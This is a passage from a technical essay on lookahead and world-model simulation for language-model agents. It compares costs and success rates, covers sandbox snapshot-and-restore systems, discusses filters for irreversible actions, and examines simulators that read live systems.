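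This study also compares lookahead with repeated trials, which the timing studies of web agents did not. With Qwen3.5-4B, four complete runs gave 22 correct answers by majority vote and 27 when the model judged the runs, against 30 for lookahead with four candidates. With Qwen3.5-9B, the better of the two selection methods tied with lookahead at 37. The repeated runs made far more real searches and page visits, while lookahead made about as many as the reactive agent. Lookahead's extra work was local model calls, and the comparison does not equalize the number of these calls across methods. With 32 candidates, lookahead makes 32 proposals, 32 predictions and 32 scores at every step.

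More candidates didn't always help. The 397-billion-parameter agent answered 79 questions correctly with four candidates and 75 with 32. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the correct answers and asked it to pick the best candidate. On GAIA, the value function picked the same candidate as GPT-5.5 in 25% of cases with four candidates, the rate expected by chance, and in 10% with 32.

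The improvement seems to come from training the helpers. When the agent's own model predicted and scored the results, as in RAP, the 4B agent averaged 8.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 8.3% for the reactive agent and 18.8% for the agent with the trained helpers. Unlike the agents in the study by Qian and colleagues, these agents never had to decide when to simulate or how to interpret the result.

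### A rule for when to simulate

An agent should simulate when the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the cost of the extra calls. Suppose the agent's first choice on a page is right with probability $p$. If it is wrong, simulating leads the agent to the right action with probability $f$. If it is right, a misleading or misread simulation makes the agent abandon it with probability $h$. With $L$ as the loss from a wrong action and $C$ as the cost of simulating, the agent should simulate if

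$$\big[(1-p)f - ph\big]\,L > C.$$

The term in brackets is the net improvement in the chance of a right choice. It is negative when $p$ exceeds $f/(f+h)$. If simulation fixes 40% of wrong choices and spoils 10% of right ones, that limit is 0.8, so an agent that is right 90% of the time should not simulate even if the calls took no compute or time. This is one plausible reason forced simulation did so badly, since agents had to simulate on all the easy steps too.

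Suppose the agent's first choice on the page of the $24.99 blanket is right 60% of the time, and simulating again corrects 40% of wrong choices and spoils 10% of right ones. Simulating then raises the chance of a right choice by $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.10$. In the illustrative task, predicting and scoring three candidates costs $0.0047 and takes 7 seconds when the calls run in parallel. If the customer's time is worth $10 an hour, the wait costs another $0.019, for a total of about $0.024. The simulation is worthwhile if a wrong click costs more than about $0.24.

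If the wrong click is "Add to cart", the agent can go back, which takes two extra steps and costs about $0.047 in time and model calls. The expected gain from simulating is then half a cent, a fifth of what the simulation costs. If the wrong click is "Buy now", the customer pays $7 too much and the expected gain is $0.70, about 29 times the cost. Simulating on this page is worth its cost if at least 3% of the agent's wrong clicks would be "Buy now". This assumes that the world model predicts the result of "Buy now" as well as it predicts the results of other clicks. If it predicts a review page instead of an order, $f$ may be close to zero for the more expensive mistake.

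To use the rule, the agent needs an estimate of $p$. It could base this on how much its samples agree, like the web agents that called an arbiter only when the vote was close. But generating 20 outputs instead of one adds $0.0089 at the same prices, nearly twice the cost of simulating all three candidates. Generating five adds $0.0019, which saves money only if the agent then skips more than 40% of its simulations. Agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

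Skipping that many calls seems realistic, since R-WoM skipped far more of its world-model calls with almost no loss in performance. In *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned when to call a visual simulator called it on 42.5% of questions, mostly those about movement or space. Its accuracy was lower on questions where it called the simulator more than once, but these were also the harder questions.

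### Learning how far to look

An agent can vary how far ahead it simulates at each step. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes shallow lookahead as short-sighted but light on compute, and deep search as needing exponentially more compute. The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan*, by Liu and colleagues, learns from examples how far to look ahead at each step.

Liu and colleagues start from recorded expert runs, in which the right action $a^*$ at each step is known. For each horizon $k$, they add $k$ imagined steps to the agent's input and measure how likely the agent is to choose $a^*$. They then label the step with the horizon that maximizes

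$$\log p(a^* \mid s, \hat{\tau}^{(k)}) - \lambda k,$$

where $s$ is the current state, $\hat{\tau}^{(k)}$ is the imagined sequence and $\lambda$ is a charge for each imagined step, set at 0.2. Suppose the agent gives the right click a probability of 0.5 without lookahead, 0.7 after one imagined step and 0.8 after two. The scores are −0.69, −0.56 and −0.62, so the label is one step. An extra imagined step has to raise the probability by at least 22% of its current value to be worth the charge.

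The agent learns to predict these labels from the current state alone. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the horizon and the actions, with the same penalty deducted from the reward for each imagined step. On 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, the Qwen3-8B agent solved 88.6% with reinforcement learning and 71.4% without it.

With a fixed horizon, success peaked at three steps and then fell, while compute kept rising. The trained agent with an adaptive horizon used about a fifth of the extra tokens that the longest lookahead at every step would have needed. Picking the horizon at random lowered success and used more compute, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments to look ahead.

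Liu and colleagues also gave agents without a world model a similar amount of compute. Without any training of the agent, the reactive agent solved 19.3% of the tasks, repeated attempts solved 20.5%, choosing among several proposed actions solved 36.4%, and lookahead solved 41.4%. As with Seer, most of the improvement came from choosing among candidates, and lookahead solved seven more tasks than that method. Among trained agents, lookahead led by 88.6% to 78.1%, or about 15 tasks.

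Even selective lookahead slows the agent considerably. The trained agent took a median of 14.2 seconds per step on two A100 graphics cards, and the median time spent imagining was 7.8 seconds. Training the agent took 35.6 GPU hours, not counting the time to train the world model.

### Foresight inside the agent

An agent could also learn to predict outcomes without a separate world model. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast and estimate its chance of solving the task before each action. The agent then needs only one model call per step, although the forecast makes the output longer.

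Zhang and colleagues found it easier to teach the model to write forecasts than to make those forecasts useful, a problem they call the format-capability gap. An ordinary version of the model trained on examples with forecasts averaged 37.4% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 38.2% when the examples had no forecasts. The forecasts looked plausible but had little connection to what happened next.

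They therefore started earlier, with 200 billion tokens of recorded agent runs. At random points in these runs, they inserted a summary of what came later and an estimated chance of success, so the model had to predict both from the preceding text. After this training, the examples with forecasts did help, and the average rose from 39.9% to 41.8%.

Reinforcement learning followed, with two rewards for the forecast. One depends on whether the predicted milestones appear later in the run. The other depends on the stated chance of success $q$ and the outcome $I$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

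$$I - (q - I)^2.$$

An agent that states an 80% chance of success receives 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails, which penalizes overconfidence. The finished model answered 50.6% of the search questions correctly, compared with 46.1% for a model given ordinary training and reinforcement learning without forecasts. A model that forecast future states but not its chance of success reached 48.7%. On competition mathematics, the finished model averaged 29.5% and the ordinary one 28.0%.

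These gains are modest for so much training, and the experiments don't compare the model with an agent that calls an external world model. Such a forecast also covers only the plan the agent has already chosen, not other candidate actions.

### Cheaper simulators

Simulation is worthwhile at more steps when each prediction takes less compute. The planner in *GATS* goes furthest in reducing that compute, using rules and logged statistics. It relies more on an action's statistics as it logs more executions, and fully after ten. When it scores a predicted state, it gives an uncertain prediction less weight and deducts a penalty. It also detects when two action sequences lead to the same state and evaluates that state only once.

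In the main comparison with LATS and a reactive agent, the planner made every prediction from the supplied rules, so the researchers tested its statistics only when they switched the rules off. It still solved every puzzle, but the statistics came from runs of the same kinds of puzzle. In a further test, the planner solved all 120 puzzles, LATS solved 88.9% and the reactive agent solved 23.9%. Some puzzles imitate flight bookings or coding, but all are synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that having the complete rules favours their planner.

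In open-ended settings, they expect rules to cover about six in ten predictions and statistics another three, leaving one in ten for a language model. If that held for the blanket shop, the 15 predictions per task would need only one or two model calls, and predictions for 1,000 tasks would cost about $1.40 instead of $14. Nobody has measured these shares on a real website.

A simulator can also use less compute by predicting less. *Lookahead-R* (Wu, Guo and Li, 2026) helps an agent choose among thousands of programming interfaces, many of which look suitable but fail when called. Its model, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, predicts the likely reply to a call, how useful it would be, the risk of failure and one of four speeds, from instant to timeout. Training treats failed calls as the slowest, so the search avoids them. If a user uploads a film poster and asks who directed the film, the model predicts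 that a text-only tool will return an error because the film's title is missing, and the search moves on to a tool that reads images.

In a test on 1,000 queries that needed a single tool, Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn:

| Version | Successful calls | Failed calls | Average latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 78.5% | 4.1% | 680 ms |
| Latency predictions shuffled | 75.2% | 5.8% | 1,120 ms |
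| Every call assumed to succeed | 61.5% | 28.3% | 1,640 ms |

In this test, predicting failure mattered much more than predicting latency, which the paper describes as the key signal for finding good tools. Failure prediction accounts for 17 points of success, compared with about 3 for latency prediction, which mainly made the chosen tools faster. The times come from execution logs, so they apparently leave out the time the model spends simulating up to 30 calls per query.

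The full system has a small lead over other ways of finding tools on the hardest of three query sets. It scored 91.4 on a measure of how near the top of the list the right tools appear, and the strongest alternative, ToolGen, scored 90.2. On single-tool queries, ToolGen led by 92.7 to 89.8.

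## Environments that can be restored and environments that cannot

Lookahead is worthwhile at more steps when predictions take less compute and time, and the same is true of tree search when restores take less. In 2026, systems researchers cut the time needed to return a sandbox to an earlier state from seconds to milliseconds. This doesn't help on a live website, which only its owner can reset. The better method therefore depends heavily on the agent's environment.

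### What it takes to go back

A coding agent changes files, starts programs and loads data into memory, so a search that restores only the files leaves the running programs in a state that no longer matches them. The simplest way to restore everything is to copy the project's files back, restart the agent's program and repeat every earlier command. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) timed this in *DeltaBox* on problems from SWE-bench Verified, and one restore took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, restarting the program and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating earlier commands took 51%. Their Monte Carlo tree search restored an earlier state about 28 times per problem, so restores alone would take more than six and a half minutes per problem.

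Dong and colleagues also tested E2B and CubeSandbox, which take snapshots of a whole virtual machine. Restores took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds, but each snapshot delayed the agent by about a second.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. An average step altered about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the layer that holds recent file changes and puts an empty layer on top, so it can restore the files by switching layers. To restore memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program and starts a new copy from it when the search returns to that point. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the frozen copy was no longer in memory. A snapshot took about 11 milliseconds, but DeltaBox takes it while the agent is waiting for the language model, so it adds no delay.

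### How much of the gap fast restores could close

Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total search time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% with DeltaBox. If a share $f$ of the time goes to handling state, removing all of it makes the search faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f},$$

which is 1.6 for 39% and 2.0 for 51%. The model calls and the agent's commands take as long as before, so even an instant restore couldn't do better. DeltaBox already achieves nearly all of this speed-up.

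But those shares come from systems that already had snapshots. A search that copies files and repeats commands has much more to gain from fast restores. Saving and restoring took about 40 seconds per problem with either snapshot system, which implies that the model calls and commands took roughly 50 seconds. Adding 395 seconds of copying and repeating would bring the total to about 450 seconds, so I estimate that fast restores would make such a search eight to ten times faster. The speedup is this large partly because the model in these searches, Qwen3-Coder-30B, responded quickly, and restores would take up a smaller share of the time with a slower model.

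The web tree search, which took a little over four times as long as WebDreamer, also restored pages by resetting the site and repeating its clicks. If restores took the same 39–51% of its time, eliminating that time would shrink the gap to between 2.0 and 2.7 times. The published timings allow for a larger effect. Tree search took 69 to 76 seconds per action, while the reactive agent took 16 to 20. If restores accounted for the entire difference, the search without them would take 199 to 223 seconds per task, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer, and lookahead would have no speed advantage. But the search also spent time scoring each page 20 times, so lookahead would probably still be somewhat faster than a search that tries one action at a time.

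Lookahead would lose its lead to a search that works in several copies of the environment at once. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies of a running program in 0.6 to 5.1 milliseconds each. If the shop in the illustrative task were that easy to copy, trying all three buttons in parallel would take 55 seconds and 20 model calls per task, compared with 75 seconds and 35 calls for lookahead.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a coding agent using copies of the real environment. They restored selected moments from the agent's own runs, had it try a different action from each, and let the new run finish. The difference between the two outcomes was the reward for the original action. This resembles Sutton's Dyna with the real environment in place of the learned model. The agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7% for ordinary training given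 the same time on the same hardware, including the time spent on copies.

An agent that can restore its environment quickly may still make poor decisions. In Graviet and Shah's Terminal-Bench experiment, retrying from scratch beat branching from snapshots, even though the snapshots worked.

### Copying browsers and heavy programs

DeltaBox restores a project's files and the program that works on them. To restore a website, a researcher would need to capture the browser, the web server and the database together. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a system that copies a whole running desktop, including the browser with its open tabs and cookies. It created sixteen copies in about 10 seconds, while CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring programs, took more than 50.

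Complete desktop tasks from OSWorld, with GPT-5.5 making the decisions, ran up to 1.9 times faster with TClone than with virtual machine copying, and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. Model calls took less than half of the time with the older methods, so reducing the remaining time could produce a gain of about this size.

The time saved per copy is larger for programs that take minutes to load. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, tested a copying system on Innovus, a chip-design program that holds gigabytes of data in memory. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds for one design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one. TimeTravelContainer copied the running session in 1.03 and 3.01 seconds, 84 and 62 times faster. The whole search speeds up far less, because Innovus still needs minutes to route a chip after each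 change.

Guo and colleagues also timed complete rounds of design checks with another program, KLayout, replaying recorded work without any model calls. Ten rounds ran between 1.7 and 9.7 times faster. On the largest design, a single round took 49 seconds instead of 2.4 hours, but ten rounds were only 9.4 times faster because the program still had to spend about 2.4 hours loading the design once. If later rounds take the same time, a hundred rounds would run about 63 times faster, so an agent that tries many small changes gains much more than one that tries a few.

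TimeTravelContainer runs without administrator rights or changes to the operating system, while DeltaBox and TClone both need an addition to the Linux kernel. TimeTravelContainer is therefore easier to use on a company's shared machines or a personal laptop.

### What a snapshot can't undo

All of these systems restore only what runs on the computer they control. If an agent orders a blanket from a live shop and then restores its browser to its state before the order, the order stands. Dong and colleagues note that undoing a change on a remote service requires help from that service, such as a transaction it can cancel or a second action that compensates for the first. TClone closes all outside connections when it copies a desktop, because a server can't treat two copies as the same visitor. Each copy must reconnect, and at that point the system can restrict the network, delay an action or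 ask a person for approval.

Many company systems have the same problem. For example, employees share one customer database, which the company may not be allowed to copy. If one branch of a search deleted a record as a test, the record would also be gone for every other branch and for the staff.

Tree search and repeated trials cannot run freely in an environment that cannot be restored, so lookahead's speed advantage over them no longer matters there. The realistic alternative is a reactive agent, which is faster than lookahead, so lookahead would have to produce enough extra successes or prevent enough serious mistakes to justify the wait.

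### Filters for irreversible actions

A search could still explore a live site if it avoided destructive actions. "Tree Search for Language Model Agents" (2024) suggests several ways to do this. A classifier could predict which actions are destructive and block them, a developer who knows the site could declare certain pages off limits, or the value function could include the restriction so that the search never carries out a destructive action. The paper also suggests training a world model to simulate such actions during the search.

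WebOperator, the later tree search by Dihan and colleagues, uses simple rules to judge whether an action can be undone. Before an action, it treats scrolling as safe, along with buttons whose labels suggest navigation, such as "back" or "search". It treats pressing Enter as risky because Enter often submits a form. After the action, it checks the type of request that the browser sent. GET requests usually only fetch data, while POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it. This second check is more reliable, but it comes too late to prevent a change such as a placed order, and can only show that the search can't go back.

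A filter also has to be very accurate. If a search comes across two irreversible buttons per task and the filter recognizes 99% of them, about 2% of tasks would still include an unwanted irreversible action. A stricter filter that blocks every POST request would stop the search from reaching the checkout page, because "Add to cart" changes stored data too. And if the task is to buy something, the last click has to be irreversible, so the search can't test the most important decision.

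The same click can also be harmless on one page and harmful on another. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) deals with deceptive web pages where an action that fits the task also does something the user didn't ask for. In the blanket shop, a ticked box next to "Place order" might sign the customer up for a monthly subscription. A filter that checks only the click would approve it, since the customer does want to place an order. The paper's system, Veer, compares the click's likely consequences with what the user authorized and, if they don't match, changes the page before clicking. Here it would clear the box.

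*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose between four kinds of step: asking the user, searching for information without changing anything, making a reversible change, and making an irreversible one. The controller learns by comparing the results of taking different kinds of step from the same saved state. Training therefore requires a restorable copy of the environment, but the trained controller can work without one.

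### Rehearsing a task before doing it once

An agent can also do all its trial and error in a simulation. In *ARTIS* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts the complete task up to five times against a simulator that predicts how each tool would respond. After each attempt, the agent judges its own work and writes suggestions. It then condenses all the attempts into one piece of advice, reads it, and does the task once in the real environment.

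| Model | No simulation | Revising each step before acting | ARTIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 27.0% | 30.5% |

The table shows success on the multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which agents complete requests by calling software functions. Out of what appear to be 800 tasks, ARTIS solved 47 to 70 more than the agent without simulation and 12 to 28 more than an agent that only reconsiders each step. So reconsidering accounts for more than half of the gain, much as choosing among several candidates did in the lookahead experiments.

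The quality of the simulator mattered too. In an early version without the summary step, Qwen3-8B did worse when it served as its own simulator than when it used no simulator. On 200 BFCL-v3 tasks, the full method solved 51 with an untrained simulator, the same number as a method that revised each step without a simulator. It solved 59 with a trained simulator and 61 with exact results from the real environment.

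Ordinary records contain mostly successful calls, so a world model trained on them can score very well on average while failing to predict the rare call that goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran many tools with deliberately faulty requests and gave rare outcomes more weight when training their simulator. If a payment tool had accepted 1,000 cards and declined 10, each declined card would count 100 times as much as each accepted one. This raised the similarity between simulated and real responses only from 97.7% to 98.2%. The agent solved five more tasks, but that difference could be chance. The idea could also help world models such as WebWorld, which tends to predict that every action will succeed.

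Two Llama 3 models gained little from rehearsal or got worse, even with a perfect simulator. This agrees with Qian and colleagues' finding that accurate foresight doesn't help every agent.

### A simulator that can look things up

The input to the ARTIS simulator includes the starting state of the environment, which works for a small benchmark but not for a company with millions of records. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator instead has read-only access to the live system.

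In the AWM method, a simulator gathers information before predicting what a proposed action would return. It can look up an item, list records, run an approved query or trace where a piece of data came from. It makes up to six such reads, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. It can also run Python code on what it has read, so it doesn't have to retype a long document from memory and risk changing it.

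A simulator that can look up information beyond the current page addresses a weakness of world models that see only that page. To predict what "Buy now" would do, it could read the shop's rule for one-click orders, then find a saved card in the customer's account.

The agent uses these predictions to simulate several complete runs of the task. The live system doesn't change during these runs, so the simulator must keep track of the simulated changes. If the agent adds a blanket to the cart in a simulated run, the real cart is still empty when the simulator reads it. When all the runs are finished, the simulator scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one on the live system.

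#### Why the order of the reads matters

Li and colleagues prove that choosing reads one at a time can be exponentially better than choosing them all in advance. Suppose a customer record points to one of $K$ accounts, that account points to one of $K$ policies, and so on for $D$ steps until the simulator reaches the information it needs. A simulator that follows the trail needs at most $D+1$ reads. One that must choose all its reads beforehand faces $K^D$ possible endpoints, and $M$ reads find the right one with a probability of at most $M/K^D$. To keep its error rate below $\delta$, it needs at least

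$$\left(1-\delta-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)K^D$$

reads, where $\beta$ is the number of bits of information at the end of the trail. With ten choices at each of three steps, an error rate of 10% and 100 bits, that is 890 reads instead of four. This is a worst case. If the proposed action already shows which record matters, the order of the reads makes no difference.

In the experiments, choosing the reads in advance lowered success by about 5 to 16 points, with the largest losses on the hardest tasks. I would treat these figures with caution because GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B lost exactly the same number of tasks in seven of the eight task groups, which is very unlikely for two different models.

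#### Results against simulation and against real runs

Li and colleagues tested AWM on τ-bench, AppWorld and OfficeBench with three models. The average success rate across all settings rose from 48.2% with one simulated run to 67.0% with the best of 16. With a simulator that makes each prediction in one step from a fixed description of the environment, it rose from 13.2% to 22.8%.

That second simulator is a weak baseline. Its description often left out records it needed, and it treated them as if they didn't exist. For example, it predicted that a folder holding 30 files was empty, and it reported no payments for a user who had sent $1,029. Qwen-AgentWorld, the Qwen Team's trained world model, is a better comparison. With Qwen3.5-35B as the agent, AWM scored an average of 12.4 points higher than Qwen-AgentWorld.

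Anyone deciding whether to use AWM on a live system needs to know how it compares with doing the task once. Li and colleagues give the numbers in their appendix. The column headed "Best of 16, four predictions each" gives figures for a version that uses more compute because it makes four predictions of every result and combines them.

| Agent and benchmark | One real run | One simulated run | Best of 16 simulated | Best of 16, four predictions each | Best of 16 real runs |
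| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64.0% | 52.4% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72.0% | 52.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 47.7% | 44.3% | 52.7% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, τ-bench | 67.7% | 64.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, AppWorld | 33.2% | 24.6% | 45.3% | 69.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, OfficeBench | 52.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

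A single simulated run always did worse than a single real one, because the agent based its later actions on predictions that were sometimes wrong. Having 16 simulated runs to choose from helped the agent beat one real run in five of the six rows, by 5 to 15 points. The exception was GPT-5.4 on AppWorld, which solved 421 of 585 tasks with one real run and 382 after 16 simulated runs.

Best of 16 with real execution beat the standard version of AWM by 2 to 36 points, and the gap was largest on AppWorld with both models. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-35B, AWM's individual predictions were right 41% of the time on AppWorld and 82% on OfficeBench. At 41% per step, only about one five-step run in 86 would be entirely right. Many of the errors must therefore be harmless, such as listing the right songs in a different order.

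One of the reference figures for Qwen3.5-35B on AppWorld looks wrong, because the success rate rises from 33.2% with one real run to 64.6% with the best of two. Two independent runs that each succeed 33.2% of the time would solve at most about 55% of the tasks, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. The GPT-5.4 rows don't have this problem.

### Is reading safe, free and permitted?

AWM depends on the assumption that reading never changes anything. The benchmarks' developers can guarantee this because they know which functions only read. Elsewhere, someone has to work out which actions are read-only. Opening an email can mark it as read, and some badly built websites cancel a subscription when a browser follows a link, which sends an ordinary GET request.

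DeltaBox faces a similar problem in identifying which steps don't need a snapshot. It treats a command as read-only only if every part of it is on a list of harmless commands, and it still saves any changed files in case the list is wrong. AWM can apply an equally strict list on a live system, but it can't add the second safeguard.

Reading also takes compute. AWM runs each prediction in a separate context and returns only the result to the main run. Without separate contexts, the full record of every lookup would stay in the agent's history. In a test on 64 OfficeBench tasks, this raised token use 9.4 times with GPT-5.4 and 8.8 times with Qwen3.5-35B. With separate contexts, AWM used about as many tokens as other simulators or fewer. But Li and colleagues don't compare its token use with a reactive agent's or report how long it takes.

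As a rough estimate for the illustrative task, if each read takes one model call, a prediction takes up to seven calls, and 16 simulated runs of five steps take up to 656 calls, compared with 5 for the reactive agent. At the same prices, that is about $0.64 per task instead of $0.006. Even with all 16 runs in parallel, the task would take about three minutes instead of 40 seconds. On τ-bench, Qwen3.5-35B gained 11 points over one real run, so each additional solved task would cost nearly $6. That is too much to spend on finding a cheaper blanket but very little compared with a mistaken refund of several hundred dollars. The real figures would be lower whenever the simulator stops reading early.

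The same task could also involve up to 480 read requests to the live system, whereas the reactive agent takes five actions. Many services charge for requests or limit them, which is why Daruki and colleagues combine tokens and tool calls into one measure of cost. *ParaAgent* (2026) lists cost, instability and privacy risks as reasons not to train agents on live services, and its simulator stores responses for reuse. AWM could also reuse responses, since its 16 runs will often need the same records.

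Permission may be the hardest condition to meet. A shopping agent can open the customer's account pages but not the shop's database, so it could look up a saved card but perhaps not the rule that decides whether "Buy now" skips the review page. A company can grant wider access, but Li and colleagues say that privacy and access restrictions might prevent it from copying its data. The same restrictions could keep a simulator from reading the data. In one of their AppWorld examples, the simulator's code filters a table of files by owner, so the table apparently included other people's files.

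AWM also assumes that the system stays the same from the first read to the final run. Nobody else uses a benchmark while an agent works on it, but in a live shop another customer can buy the last blanket during those three minutes. A database also doesn't contain a customer's next message, so on τ-bench the simulator presumably has to invent the replies, and the real customer may answer differently once the agent starts the chosen run.
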